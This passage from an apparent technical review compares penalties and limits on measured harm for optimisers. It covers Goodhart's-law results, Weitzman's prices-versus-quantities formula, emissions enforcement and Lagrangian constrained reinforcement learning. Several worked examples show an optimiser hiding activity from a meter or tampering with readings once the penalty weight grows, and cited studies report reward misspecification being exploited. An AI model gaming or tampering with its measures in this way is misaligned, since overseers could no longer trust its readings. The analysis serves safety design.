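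For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value over all options. A correlation of 0.9 would then justify keeping no fewer than about half of them, and a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter when the errors are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.98, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough condition allows selection down to about five options in a million.

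Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about accepting any option that scores above a threshold. They note that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually leaves the average true value no higher than with no selection. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

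To find out which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 generated texts with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are thin-tailed. They also expect independence to fail in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the tail result to training itself, where stronger optimisation increasingly selects models with a large gap between the training objective and the real goal.

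### When the error depends on the harm

Many measures of harm break the independence assumption because they are counts or probabilities, which can't fall below zero. The gap H − M therefore can't exceed the true harm, and a very large gap is possible only where the harm is very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly point out that if the score itself has no long upper tail, the large positive errors come from options with terrible true values.

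In their worst case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thicker where the true value is lower. A designer who checked only the mean and variance would miss this difference. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the options kept falls without limit.

In a simulation of a content recommender, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used a score that underestimated how strongly users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The correlation between score and true value was 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the recommender. The best setting had a true value of 56,539, but the setting with the highest score had a true value of 986. They present this as an example of how feedback can produce very large errors, not as evidence about real recommenders.

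*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two specific cases. It calls the outcome benign if the score stops being correlated with the true value but the true value still rises to its maximum. The outcome is weak if the true value stays below its maximum, and strong if the true value falls to its minimum.

In the first case, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, the outcome is benign whatever the covariance. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the options kept is approximately

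m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, independent errors give 0.8m. A covariance of 0.25 lowers this to 0.71m, because error makes up more of each high score. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to m. The condition that a is larger than b matters. With a = 0.25, b = 1 and c = −0.4, the formula gives about −0.33m, so stricter selection steadily lowers the expected true value. But in that example the score and the true value are negatively correlated from the start, which a basic check would reveal.

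The second case pairs an exponentially distributed true value with a heavy-tailed error whose largest values occur where the true value is near zero. The true value falls to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it would fall back only to the average. A lighter tail makes the fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. If error density falls as 1/xᵇ, where b is now the tail exponent, the average true value at a threshold ten times the smallest error is about 1/100 for b = 3 and 1/1,000 for b = 4. To predict the outcome, a designer therefore needs to know which options have the largest errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

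### More capable optimisers

A more capable optimiser can search more options and carry out more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early evidence that this can worsen the results of a flawed objective. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, epidemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. As they made the agents' neural networks larger, true reward fell for five of the nine, suddenly in four of those cases.

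In one traffic task, the true aim was short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the others. Larger ones stopped the car from merging, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

The kind of flaw seems to have affected whether true reward fell. In four of the nine cases, the reward included the right quantities but gave one of them the wrong weight, and true reward fell in only one of these. In the other five, the reward used a different quantity or covered only part of the system, and true reward fell in four. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits the idea that leaving a harm out of the measure is worse than giving its penalty the wrong weight. The flawed reward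 and the true reward were strongly positively correlated in most cases, but this gave little protection against a fall in true reward.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments on small artificial tasks. They explain this geometrically, with the possible policies as the points of a solid with flat faces. Training first moves straight in the direction that most increases the flawed reward. This also increases the true reward if the direction that most increases the true reward is less than 90 degrees away. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. A limit on expected cost adds another flat face to the solid, so the true reward can also start to fall where training meets the limit.

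Stopping before the turn prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. Stopping early also requires a bound on how far apart the two directions are, and it may not prevent any falls if that bound is wrong.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a stand-in objective needs if a highly capable agent is to maximise it safely. Their agent knows its environment and judges options only by their outcomes. The designer has to fix the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about. Under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least

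(1/p) × D(v, q)

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. The threshold v is the lowest average true value that counts as safe, and q is roughly the true value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, here between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability q.

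With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to be right about a long list of alternatives.

For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate seems less certain than the theorem. The figure for one outcome reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that singling one out takes about as much information as describing it in full. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but real preferences have a lot of structure. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar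 outcomes. It gives a much lower bound if some groups are easy to reach, but Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are often attainable or unattainable together.

The result favours neither a penalty nor a limit. A penalty on measured outcomes is part of the stand-in objective. If the agent can predict outcomes with certainty, a limit is also part of it, because the objective can rank every outcome over the limit below every outcome within it.

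Limiting an agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer supplies, some objective, combined with some degree of restraint on the agent, leads to a better result than acting with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It restrains the agent by keeping it close to those uninformed policies, much as other designs keep a system close to a trusted policy. The theorem gives no way to find a useful degree of restraint, and an agent restrained like this gives up some of the value that greater capability could produce.

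### The pressure from a penalty and from a limit

The pressure on a measure is what the optimiser gains by lowering the reading by one unit without reducing the harm. Under a penalty, this gain stays at λ until the reading can fall no further. Under a limit that doesn't bind, the gain is zero. Under a binding limit, the gain is the multiplier, because each unit removed from the reading makes room for another unit of activity.

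Suppose 100 equally harmful options have independent normal errors, and their benefits also vary normally and independently of the errors. The optimiser picks the best option under each restraint, and the table gives the average gap at that option. The limit figures assume that at least one option passes.

| Restraint | Average gap at the chosen option, in SDs of error |
|---|---|
| Limit 3 SDs above the true harm | 0.00 |
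| Limit 1 SD above the true harm | 0.29 |
| Limit equal to the true harm | 0.80 |
| Limit 2 SDs below the true harm | 2.37 |
| Penalty, with error affecting scores a tenth as much as benefit | 0.25 |
| Penalty, with error and benefit affecting scores equally | 1.8 |
| Penalty, with all benefits equal | 2.5 |

A loose limit or a weak penalty causes little distortion in the reading at the chosen option, while a strict limit distorts it about as much as a strong penalty. Increasing the number of options to 10,000 raises the distortion under the penalty by about half but doesn't change it under the limit. The limit has this advantage only when benefit is unrelated to harm. If more harmful options have more benefit, a larger search takes the optimiser further over the limit, as in the earlier example.

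An optimiser may also be able to lower a reading deliberately. In the base example, with λ = 6 and b = 4, suppose it can hide activity from the meter, but each hidden unit reduces its payoff by 3. Under the penalty, that loss is smaller than the charge of 6 on a metered unit, so it hides everything and chooses x = 7, where one more unit adds 3 to the benefit. Under the limit, it also chooses x = 7, but hides only the three units above the ceiling. True harm is 7 in both cases, while the reading is 0 under the penalty and 4 under the limit.

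For any hiding cost k below 6, true harm is again the same under both instruments, at 10 − k. Above 6, the optimiser has no reason to hide harm under either, because the limit's multiplier is also 6. A limit of 12 does not bind, so the optimiser would hide nothing at any value of k, but it would cause the full 10 units of harm.

A limit that doesn't bind keeps a measure informative for longer than a penalty does, but a binding limit may not. A loose limit can start to bind when the optimiser becomes more capable or the benefit grows. In the earlier example where marginal benefit rises to 20 − x, the limit of 4 has a multiplier of 16. With a hiding cost of 10, the optimiser would hide six units under the limit and none under the penalty of 6. The limit would still result in less harm (10 units instead of 14), but the measure would read 4 under the limit and a correct 14 under the penalty.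 Training algorithms that adjust λ to enforce a limit can also keep raising λ while the measured harm stays too high, so the pressure can exceed that of a fixed penalty.

A binding limit also makes readings less informative when nobody hides anything. Suppose marginal benefit is 8 − x, 10 − x and 12 − x on three tasks, and the measure is correct. The penalty of 6 gives readings of 2, 4 and 6, while the limit of 4 gives a reading of 4 on all three. If the measure's errors differ between tasks, the readings under the limit are still all 4, so they can't show which task causes the most harm. The readings under the penalty still differ, and they rank the tasks correctly if the errors are small.

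## Choosing between a price and a quantity under uncertainty

In the earlier examples, whether a penalty or a limit did better often depended on the slopes of the curves. In 1974, Weitzman derived a formula for this dependence when the planner doesn't know the curves exactly. His price is a payment or charge for each unit, like a penalty, and his quantity is an order to produce a set amount, like a binding limit. He assumes that the planner measures output correctly, so the planner can be wrong only about costs and benefits.

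An amount q of some good brings society a benefit B(q) and costs its producer C(q). For pollution, Weitzman treats clean air as the good, so q is the amount of pollution removed, B(q) is the harm avoided, and C(q) is what the factory gives up to remove it. The planner commits in advance to one price or one quantity. If the planner sets a price p, the producer learns its own costs and then chooses the q that maximises pq − C(q). If the planner sets a quantity, the producer makes that amount. A schedule that varied with circumstances would do better than either, but Weitzman sets it aside as too hard to draw up and understand.

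### Deriving the formula

Let q̂ be the best quantity to order. Near q̂, Weitzman approximates the marginal cost and marginal benefit by straight lines:

marginal cost = C′ + u + C″(q − q̂)

marginal benefit = B′ + v + B″(q − q̂)

C′ and B′ are the expected marginal cost and marginal benefit at q̂. The slope C″ is positive because each further unit costs more than the last, and the slope B″ is negative because each further unit is worth less. The planner does not know the shifts u and v, which average zero and are independent of each other, and u has variance σ². The derivation takes five steps.

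1. At the best quantity, expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, so B′ = C′.
2. Under a price p, the producer expands until its marginal cost equals p. Output therefore differs from q̂ by (p − C′ − u)/C″.
3. The best price is C′, which makes output equal q̂ on average. Any other price would move the average away from q̂ without reducing the spread. Under the best price, the difference between output and q̂ is d = −u/C″.
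4. Producing q̂ + d instead of q̂ changes the net benefit by (v − u)d + (B″ − C″)d²/2.
5. On average, vd is zero because u and v are independent, −ud is σ²/C″, and d² is σ²/C″².

Adding these averages gives the expected advantage of the price over the quantity:

Δ = σ²/C″ + (B″ − C″)σ²/(2C″²) = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

The first term is negative and the second is positive. Their sum has the same sign as C″ + B″, so the price is better when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and the quantity is better when it is flatter.

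For a numerical example of each sign, suppose the marginal cost is q + u, where u is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so C″ = 1 and σ² = 4. The best quantity and the best price are both 10 in both columns of the table. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for high costs and the second for low costs.

| | Flatter benefits | Steeper benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected marginal benefit | 15 − 0.5q | 40 − 3q |
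| Ideal output | 8.67, 11.33 | 9.5, 10.5 |
| Output under the price | 8, 12 | 8, 12 |
| Output under the quantity | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Expected loss under the price | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss under the quantity | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Δ | 1 | −4 |

When costs are high, ideal output is somewhat lower. The quantity keeps output from falling at all, while the price makes it fall too far, because the producer doesn't account for each unit being worth more when there are fewer of them. The error in output under the price is always |B″|/C″ times the error under the quantity, so it is half as large with the flatter benefits and three times as large with the steeper ones.

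### What the formula leaves out and what it punishes

The variance of v doesn't appear in the formula. A change in the benefit changes the ideal output, but the producer responds only to its own costs and to the price or the order. Not knowing v therefore causes the same loss under either instrument. Similarly, uncertainty about how harmful each unit is isn't a reason to choose a penalty over a limit, or a limit over a penalty, as long as that uncertainty is unrelated to the optimiser's benefit.

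Benefits are sharply curved when missing a target by a little is much worse than hitting it. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for each flight would bring in the cheapest aircraft, but it might bring in more than the rescue needs, or too few, which would be a disaster. Ordering the right number might bring in some expensive aircraft, but the rescue could go ahead.

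Weitzman also thought that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. With the flatter benefits and σ² = 4, Δ equals 2/C″ − 1/C″², which is never more than 1, whatever the slope of marginal cost. If C″ is 0.5, the two instruments tie, and if C″ is 0.25, the price is worse by 8. As C″ approaches zero, the price's disadvantage grows without limit, because a small change in costs then causes a large change in output. The price can have a very large advantage only if both curves are nearly flat and the marginal cost curve is still steeper.

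The formula is least reliable in these cases because the straight-line approximation relies on output staying near q̂. Weitzman gives a second reason for caution: the planner may not know the slopes either. If the producer's response to a price varies around its expected value with a relative variance of δ², the negative term grows by a factor of 1 + δ² and the positive term stays the same. In the case with flatter benefits, Δ becomes 1 − δ².

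A price does better relative to quotas when there are several producers, because it draws more output from those whose costs turn out to be low, while separate quotas fix each producer's share in advance. If n similar producers have independent cost shifts, each with the original variance, the negative term shrinks to 1/n of its size. With the steeper benefits, the terms are −6 and 2 for one producer but −1.5 and 2 for four, so the price becomes better by 0.5. This gain disappears if all the producers' costs rise and fall together. A planner can also avoid the waste of fixed shares by setting a total and letting producers trade parts of it, as in a market for pollution permits.

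### When costs and benefits move together

If u and v are not independent, the average of vd is no longer zero. It equals −σ_uv/C″, where σ_uv is the covariance of the two shifts, and the formula becomes

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + (σ² − 2σ_uv)/(2C″).

Weitzman gives this correction in a footnote. A positive covariance means that removing pollution tends to cost more when it does more good. For example, a heatwave might make smog more harmful and also raise demand for electricity, making it more expensive to run power stations less. Under a price, producers remove less pollution when their costs are high, which in this case is when removal does the most good. A negative covariance favours the price, because producers then cut back when removal matters least.

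In the case with flatter benefits, Δ is 1 − σ_uv. If v also has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with u is 0.5, the covariance is 2 and Δ falls from 1 to −1, so the quantity becomes the better choice. In the case with steeper benefits, Δ is −4 − σ_uv. A perfect negative correlation would make the covariance −4 and Δ zero, so the price could at best tie with the quantity.

*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) drew attention to this correction. For the previous two decades, environmental economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between a price and a quantity. Stavins concluded that, with plausible values, the correction can change the better choice from a price to a quantity, and that a change in the other direction is less likely. This suggests that a fixed penalty works badly for an artificial optimiser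 whose riskiest actions are most rewarding in the situations where they do the most harm.

### When the planner can't measure output well

Weitzman argues that producers can't disguise the facts once a plan is in force if the planner can accurately monitor output under a price and operating costs under a quantity. In another footnote, he describes a case where this fails because it is expensive to measure output on a continuous scale but cheap to test whether it has reached a given level. A price needs the continuous measurement, so it may be at a great disadvantage from the start. His example is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but checking that the mine has installed a required technology is fairly easy.

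The formula has no term for errors in the measure, but one can be added. A constant error affects only the quantity, as in the earlier examples, and an error in the slope that leaves the reading correct at q̂ affects only the price. Suppose the constant error averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent of costs. Output under the quantity then also has variance τ² around its target, which adds (C″ − B″)τ²/2 to Δ. With the steeper benefits, this is 2τ², so an error with a standard deviation of 1.4 units cancels the quantity's advantage of 4. Suppose instead that the slope is wrong by a random fraction with standard deviation ω. With the flatter benefits, this subtracts 75ω² from Δ, so an error of about 12% cancels the price's advantage of 1.

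These calculations assume that the planner measures the right thing with some error. In *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, Montero (2004) studies a regulator who observes each firm's abatement technology, and so its emissions per unit of output, but not its output. The model is based on a programme in Santiago, Chile, for about 600 sources of airborne particles. Because the authorities couldn't observe how many hours a boiler or oven ran, they required permits for the most each source could emit in a year.

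Montero compares a standard, which requires every firm to have the same emission rate, with tradable permits, which cap total assumed emissions and let firms decide among themselves who cuts. In his model, the permits have the same effect as a tax on assumed emissions, so he is effectively comparing a price on an imperfect measure with a separate limit on each firm.

An invented example shows how the price can do worse. Factory A runs for 100 hours a week and factory B for 20, and each emits one unit an hour without a filter. The regulator can't observe the hours, so it assumes 100 for both.

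| Policy | Cut in A's rate | Cut in B's rate | Assumed emissions | True emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 30% | 140 | 84 |
| Permits, filters cheaper for B | 0% | 60% | 140 | 108 |
| Permits, filters cheaper for A | 60% | 0% | 140 | 60 |

The measured total is the same each time. Trading moves the cuts to the factory that can make them more cheaply, and true emissions rise or fall depending on whether that factory runs longer than the other.

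In Montero's model, permits never cost firms more than standards do, but they can lead to higher emissions in two situations. In the first, shown in the table's second row, the firms with the largest output also find it most expensive to abate. In the second, cleaner technology makes production more expensive, so the firms that abate most produce less, and dirtier firms account for a larger share of output. Standards can be better overall only if at least one of these conditions holds. In his simulations, permits gave 33% more net social benefit than standards in one case and 8% less in another. If all firms are identical, the two policies give the same result.

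*Environmental Regulation* (Macho-Stadler, 2006) is more favourable to prices. In its model, firms report their own emissions, and the regulator can audit only some of them. An audit reveals a firm's true emissions exactly, and a firm that hid emissions is fined. For a given number of audits, the lowest total emissions the regulator can achieve with a tax are no higher than with standards or tradable permits. They are strictly lower than with standards if the fine rises more than proportionally with the amount hidden.

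To see why, let x in the base example be a factory's emissions, and compare a tax of 6 with a standard of 4. Suppose the regulator audits the factory one time in four, and the fine for hiding d units is 8d + d². Under the tax, the factory reports zero and emits 5.33. Under the standard, it reports 4 and emits 6.67. Because the first four units are legal under the standard, the factory has only 2.67 units to hide, so the fine for hiding one more is smaller than under the tax. To cut emissions to 4, the regulator would have to audit 37.5% of the time under the tax and 75% of the time under the standard.

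This advantage depends on the fine. A fine of 16 for each hidden unit would lead to emissions of 6 under both instruments. The ranking reverses if the regulator keeps the fine of 8d + d² but applies it to all of a violator's emissions, including the first four units. A factory that exceeded the standard would then do best at x = 5.33, with an expected payoff of 21.3. Its payoff from staying at 4 is 32, so it complies, and the standard beats the tax. This rule works like the negligence rule in accident law.

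Macho-Stadler also cites earlier work on the drawbacks of tradable permits. Keeler (1991) found that permits can lead to more violations than uniform standards when audit probabilities and fines are the same for all firms, and Malik (1992) found that permits may cost more to enforce.

Montero's model and Macho-Stadler's differ mainly in whether the regulator can ever find out the true emissions. In Macho-Stadler's model, an audit reveals them, and the threat of an audit gives firms a reason to reduce true emissions whatever they report. In Montero's model, the regulator never sees output, so firms have no incentive to reduce output to lower emissions. A price on the part that the regulator can see may then shift production towards dirtier firms. Occasional exact checks therefore help a price more than frequent readings that always miss the same part of the harm, provided that the fine for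 hiding harm is high enough.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Weitzman's planner doesn't know which cost curve is correct but knows how likely each one is. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that climate policymakers don't have these probabilities. He considers every probability distribution that the evidence allows and judges each policy by its highest expected total cost under any of them. Total cost is the cost of cutting emissions plus the damage from those that remain.

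Suppose the evidence only sets bounds on the cost curve, on marginal cost and on the slope of marginal cost. Hill proves that the best quantity is then never worse than the best price. It is strictly better if the price could lead to a range of outcomes and the slope is known only to be positive.

The case with flatter benefits illustrates the proof. Let q be the cut in emissions, and suppose marginal cost is now at most q. The best quantity is still 10, and in the worst case the cost of cutting is 50. On the highest cost curve, any tax other than 10 leads to the wrong cut, so it does worse than the quantity. A tax of 10 does equally well on that curve, but it does worse than the quantity's worst case on another. Suppose marginal cost equals q up to 9 and then rises by only 0.2 per unit. The tax then leads to a cut of 14. Cutting costs 88, compared with 50 in the quantity's worst case, and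 the extra cut prevents damage worth only 36, so the total cost is 2 higher.

Hill also gives a condition that guarantees the quantity is strictly better than the price. When the highest marginal cost has a slope of 1 and marginal damage has a slope of 0.5, the condition holds if the lowest possible slope of marginal cost is below a third. Weitzman's formula would favour the price if the slope of marginal cost were known to be 1.

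In most real cases the probabilities are only partly known, and Hill derives a second result for these. One term resembles Weitzman's formula and grows with the variance of outcomes under the tax. The other grows with the disagreement between the possible distributions and usually favours the quantity. The result therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty is larger. Hill argues that for climate policy it is the uncertainty about which distribution is right, because the latest report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives no firm bounds on how steeply marginal costs rise. He contacted 14 of the 16 lead authors of the relevant chapter. Five replied, and several warned against drawing strong conclusions about marginal costs from the chapter's data.

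This result depends largely on the choice of criterion. Judging policies by their worst case favours an instrument that keeps the cut fixed, but a planner willing to assign even rough probabilities might prefer a price. Hill also assumes that a quantity policy delivers exactly the cut the planner chose. If the measure could be wrong by an unknown amount, the worst case under a quantity policy would also be worse.

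### Linear payments and thresholds

A penalty is linear in the measure, since each unit adds the same amount, while a limit is a threshold. Separately, economists who study pay argue for linear schemes because these are harder to game.

Suppose a factory pays a fixed fine for any day on which it emits more than 10 units, and it would normally emit 14 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. It can avoid the fine without reducing its total by moving some work to Tuesday, so that it emits 10 each day. A per-unit charge would give it no reason to do this, because it would pay for 20 units either way. Carroll and Meng (2016) study the general idea that linear contracts are reliable because they give the same incentive at every point, in *Robust contracting with additive noise*.

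Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave a well-known argument for linear pay. In their model, a worker influences profits over a period of time, and the best pay scheme is a linear function of total profit. They attribute this partly to the worker's wide choice of strategies, which lets the worker exploit complicated schemes. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues that the result comes instead from the model's assumptions about risk and time, which make the best incentive at each moment independent of what has happened so far.

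Carroll's own model addresses gaming more directly. An employer knows only some of the things a worker could do, and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Pay can't fall below zero. He proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best linear one.

In his example, the worker receives a third of output and has a known action with an expected payoff of 400 after costs. The worker will choose an unknown action only if its expected payoff is also at least 400. The employer receives twice as much of the output as the worker, so the employer's expected payoff is at least 800.

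A threshold gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the known action costs the worker 100 and produces either 600 or 2,400, with equal probability. A linear scheme that gives the worker a third of output pays 500 on average, or 400 after the cost. A bonus of 1,000 for reaching 1,200 is worth the same to the worker, and the known action earns the employer 1,000 on average under either scheme. But the worker might also have a costless action that produces 1,200 slightly more than 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus scheme, the worker would prefer this action, and the employer would receive only about 80 on average. Under the linear scheme, the worker would reject it, because a third of its average output is only about 160.

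Carroll assumes that the employer observes output itself. His result therefore protects against a worker who exploits the shape of the contract, but not against one who falsifies the measure. He also says that the model doesn't suit cases where the worker could gain a lot privately from undesirable actions, such as stealing the output. His result suggests that a linear penalty gives an artificial optimiser no special reason to land just below a threshold.

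A threshold also makes emissions cluster. Suppose the marginal benefit to a factory of emitting x units is a − x, where a varies evenly between 2 and 12 across many factories, and each factory pays a fixed fine of 8 if it emits more than 4. Exceeding the threshold is worth (a − 4)²/2 to a factory, which is more than the fine only if a is above 8. So 20% of the factories emit less than 4, 40% emit exactly 4, none emit between 4 and 8, and 40% emit more than 8. Under a charge of 2 per unit, their emissions would instead be spread evenly between 0 and 10.

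Clustering makes an error at the threshold more serious. If every meter reads 10% too low, each factory in the cluster emits 4.44 units instead of 4, and none of them shows up as a violator. In Macho-Stadler's model, reports can cluster at the standard even if emissions do not, because when audits are rare, every factory that exceeds the standard reports that it has exactly met it.

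## Enforcing limits in training, and tests against fixed penalties

A learning agent can't obey a limit on harm at first, as a factory can obey an emissions cap, because it starts with a poor policy and changes it a little in each round of training. Most training algorithms therefore enforce the limit through a penalty with an adjustable weight, which they raise while measured harm is above the limit and lower while it is below.

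The standard rule, applied after each round k, is

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α(Cₖ − b)).

Here Cₖ is the measured cost in that round, b is the limit, and α is a step size. The weight never goes below zero, because a negative weight would reward harm.

In the base example, suppose the limit is 4, the measure is correct and α is 0.5. Suppose also that in each round the optimiser picks x = 10 − λ, the best choice for the current weight λ.

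| Round | Weight λ | Choice x | Excess over the limit | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 5.625 |

The weight approaches 6, the limit's multiplier, without anyone needing to know the benefit curve. If the benefit grows during training, the weight rises to match. But once training ends, the agent keeps its last policy, and the weight no longer adjusts to later changes.

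*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proves that, under this rule, the average measured cost over K rounds exceeds the limit by at most (final weight − starting weight)/(αK). In the table, the average excess over four rounds is 2.81, which equals the bound, 5.625/(0.5 × 4). If the weight levels off, the average measured cost must meet the limit in the long run. Any number of individual rounds can still exceed the limit, and the bound applies only to measured cost.

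### When no honest choice meets the limit

Suppose the meter reads x + 5, so it shows 5 even when the optimiser does nothing. No choice of x brings the reading down to 4. The optimiser stops all activity once the weight passes 10, but the weight keeps rising by 0.5 every round. A fixed penalty of 6 would still lead to x = 4, because the extra 5 is the same for every option.

The rising weight also increases the incentive to tamper with the meter. Suppose the optimiser can tamper, but loses 8 from its objective for each unit it removes from the reading. With a correct meter, the weight stops at 6, so tampering is never worthwhile. With the faulty meter, the weight passes 8, and the best way to meet the limit is then to choose x = 2 and remove three units from the reading. The fixed penalty of 6 leads to no tampering with either meter.

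Without a cap, the weight would eventually outweigh any drawback of tampering. A cap prevents this, but once the weight reaches it, the limit works as an ordinary penalty. The same problem can arise when a language model's cost model scores even safe responses slightly above zero. If no useful response scores zero or less, the weight keeps rising under a limit of zero.

### Overshoot and abrupt switching

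Real agents don't find their best choice in every round, so harm can exceed the limit for a while even when the measure is correct. In the base example, suppose α is 0.2 and the agent starts at x = 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards its current best choice each round. Harm passes the limit of 4 in round 3, peaks at 7.4 in round 8 and falls back below 4 in round 20. By then the weight is 6.8, which is too high, so harm falls to 3.5 before settling at 4.

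Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this behaviour using control theory. The weight is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising for as long as the excess lasts and peaks just as the excess ends. If training is continuous, their equations reduce in the base example to

ẍ + ẋ + α(x − 4) = 0,

where ẋ is the speed at which x changes during training and ẍ is its acceleration. The same equation describes a mass on a spring. The middle term acts as friction, and its coefficient is the rate at which marginal benefit falls, which is 1 here. If the benefit curve is nearly straight, there is almost no friction, and the swings take a long time to die out.

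Stooke and colleagues set the weight from three quantities: the running total of excesses, the current excess and the latest rise in measured harm. Engineers call this proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. The current excess damps oscillation, and the latest rise lets the weight respond before the harm reaches the limit. They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots travel to goals among hazards. The standard rule caused overshoot or oscillation in most environments, and adding the current excess removed most of the oscillation while rewards stayed high. A larger α also reduced oscillation, but it made the weight jump between extremes, and the agents received less reward.

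Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out a different source of instability. If the algorithm holds the policy fixed and solves exactly for the penalty weight, instead of adjusting it in small steps, the weight is zero when the policy's cost is below the limit and the highest allowed value when it is above. With a limit of 25 and a maximum weight of 10, a cost of 24.9 gives a weight of 0 and a cost of 25.1 gives a weight of 10. This jump happens even if the costs are exact, but it also means that a 1% measurement error near the limit can switch the penalty fully on or off.

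Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a gradual rise. In the simplest case, where every run of the agent has the same cost c, their weight is 0.1 × (2c − 25), kept between 0 and 10. It starts to rise at a cost of 12.5, half the limit, and reaches 2.5 at the limit. When costs differ between runs, the costs of high-reward runs count more in the formula.

In tests on two simulated walking robots with a limit on speeding, this reduced the share of training updates over the limit, compared with the standard rule, from 38.7% to 6.7% for the four-legged Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% for the two-legged Walker2d. In the main comparison, the standard rule's final average cost on Ant was 22.5, within the limit of 25, so checking only the final agent would miss most of these violations.

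Part of the improvement comes from penalising earlier. A variant that also started penalising at half the limit, but didn't adapt its starting point to current costs, was over the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. The smoother formula didn't make the weight steadier. On Ant, the weight changed more than ten times as much per update, on average, as under the standard rule.

### Why learned cost estimates come out too low

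An algorithm can adjust the weight using recorded costs alone, but the agent also has to learn which actions to change. Most algorithms teach it this by training a cost critic, a model that predicts the total cost that will follow an action. Gao and colleagues explain why these predictions tend to be too low.

When an agent is over its limit, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so the optimizer's curse applies again. With three equally costly actions and the same kind of errors as in the earlier example, the lowest prediction is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. Here, this low prediction also becomes part of the training data, because the critic learns the cost of an action partly from its own prediction for the next step. If ten successive steps each add this error, the prediction for the first step is 8.5 standard deviations too low.

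These errors are especially harmful in dangerous situations. An action with a high reward and a high cost looks acceptable if the critic underestimates the cost, so the agent tries it more often. The bias also arises mainly when the agent is over the limit, since that is when training selects for low predicted cost.

Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested both PID control and constrained policy optimization, which restricts each update directly. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low for both methods in several environments.

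Their remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and raises the predicted cost of similar states. This brought the average error close to zero and reduced violations. Adding a constant to the cost estimates worked less well. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, and the agents earned less reward. A constant makes every state look more dangerous, but it doesn't help the agent tell dangerous states from safe ones. In these experiments the environment reported each immediate cost correctly, so the errors came only from predicting future costs.

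Shmueli and Shperberg measured a similar bias in agents that train mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. Over 14 simulated steps, the model's predicted cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33% in a StarCraft battle and 35% for a simulated running robot. In the StarCraft battle, the model's predictions of immediate costs had an average bias of less than 1%. The evidence there suggests that the model mostly failed to predict how the team would get into costly situations.

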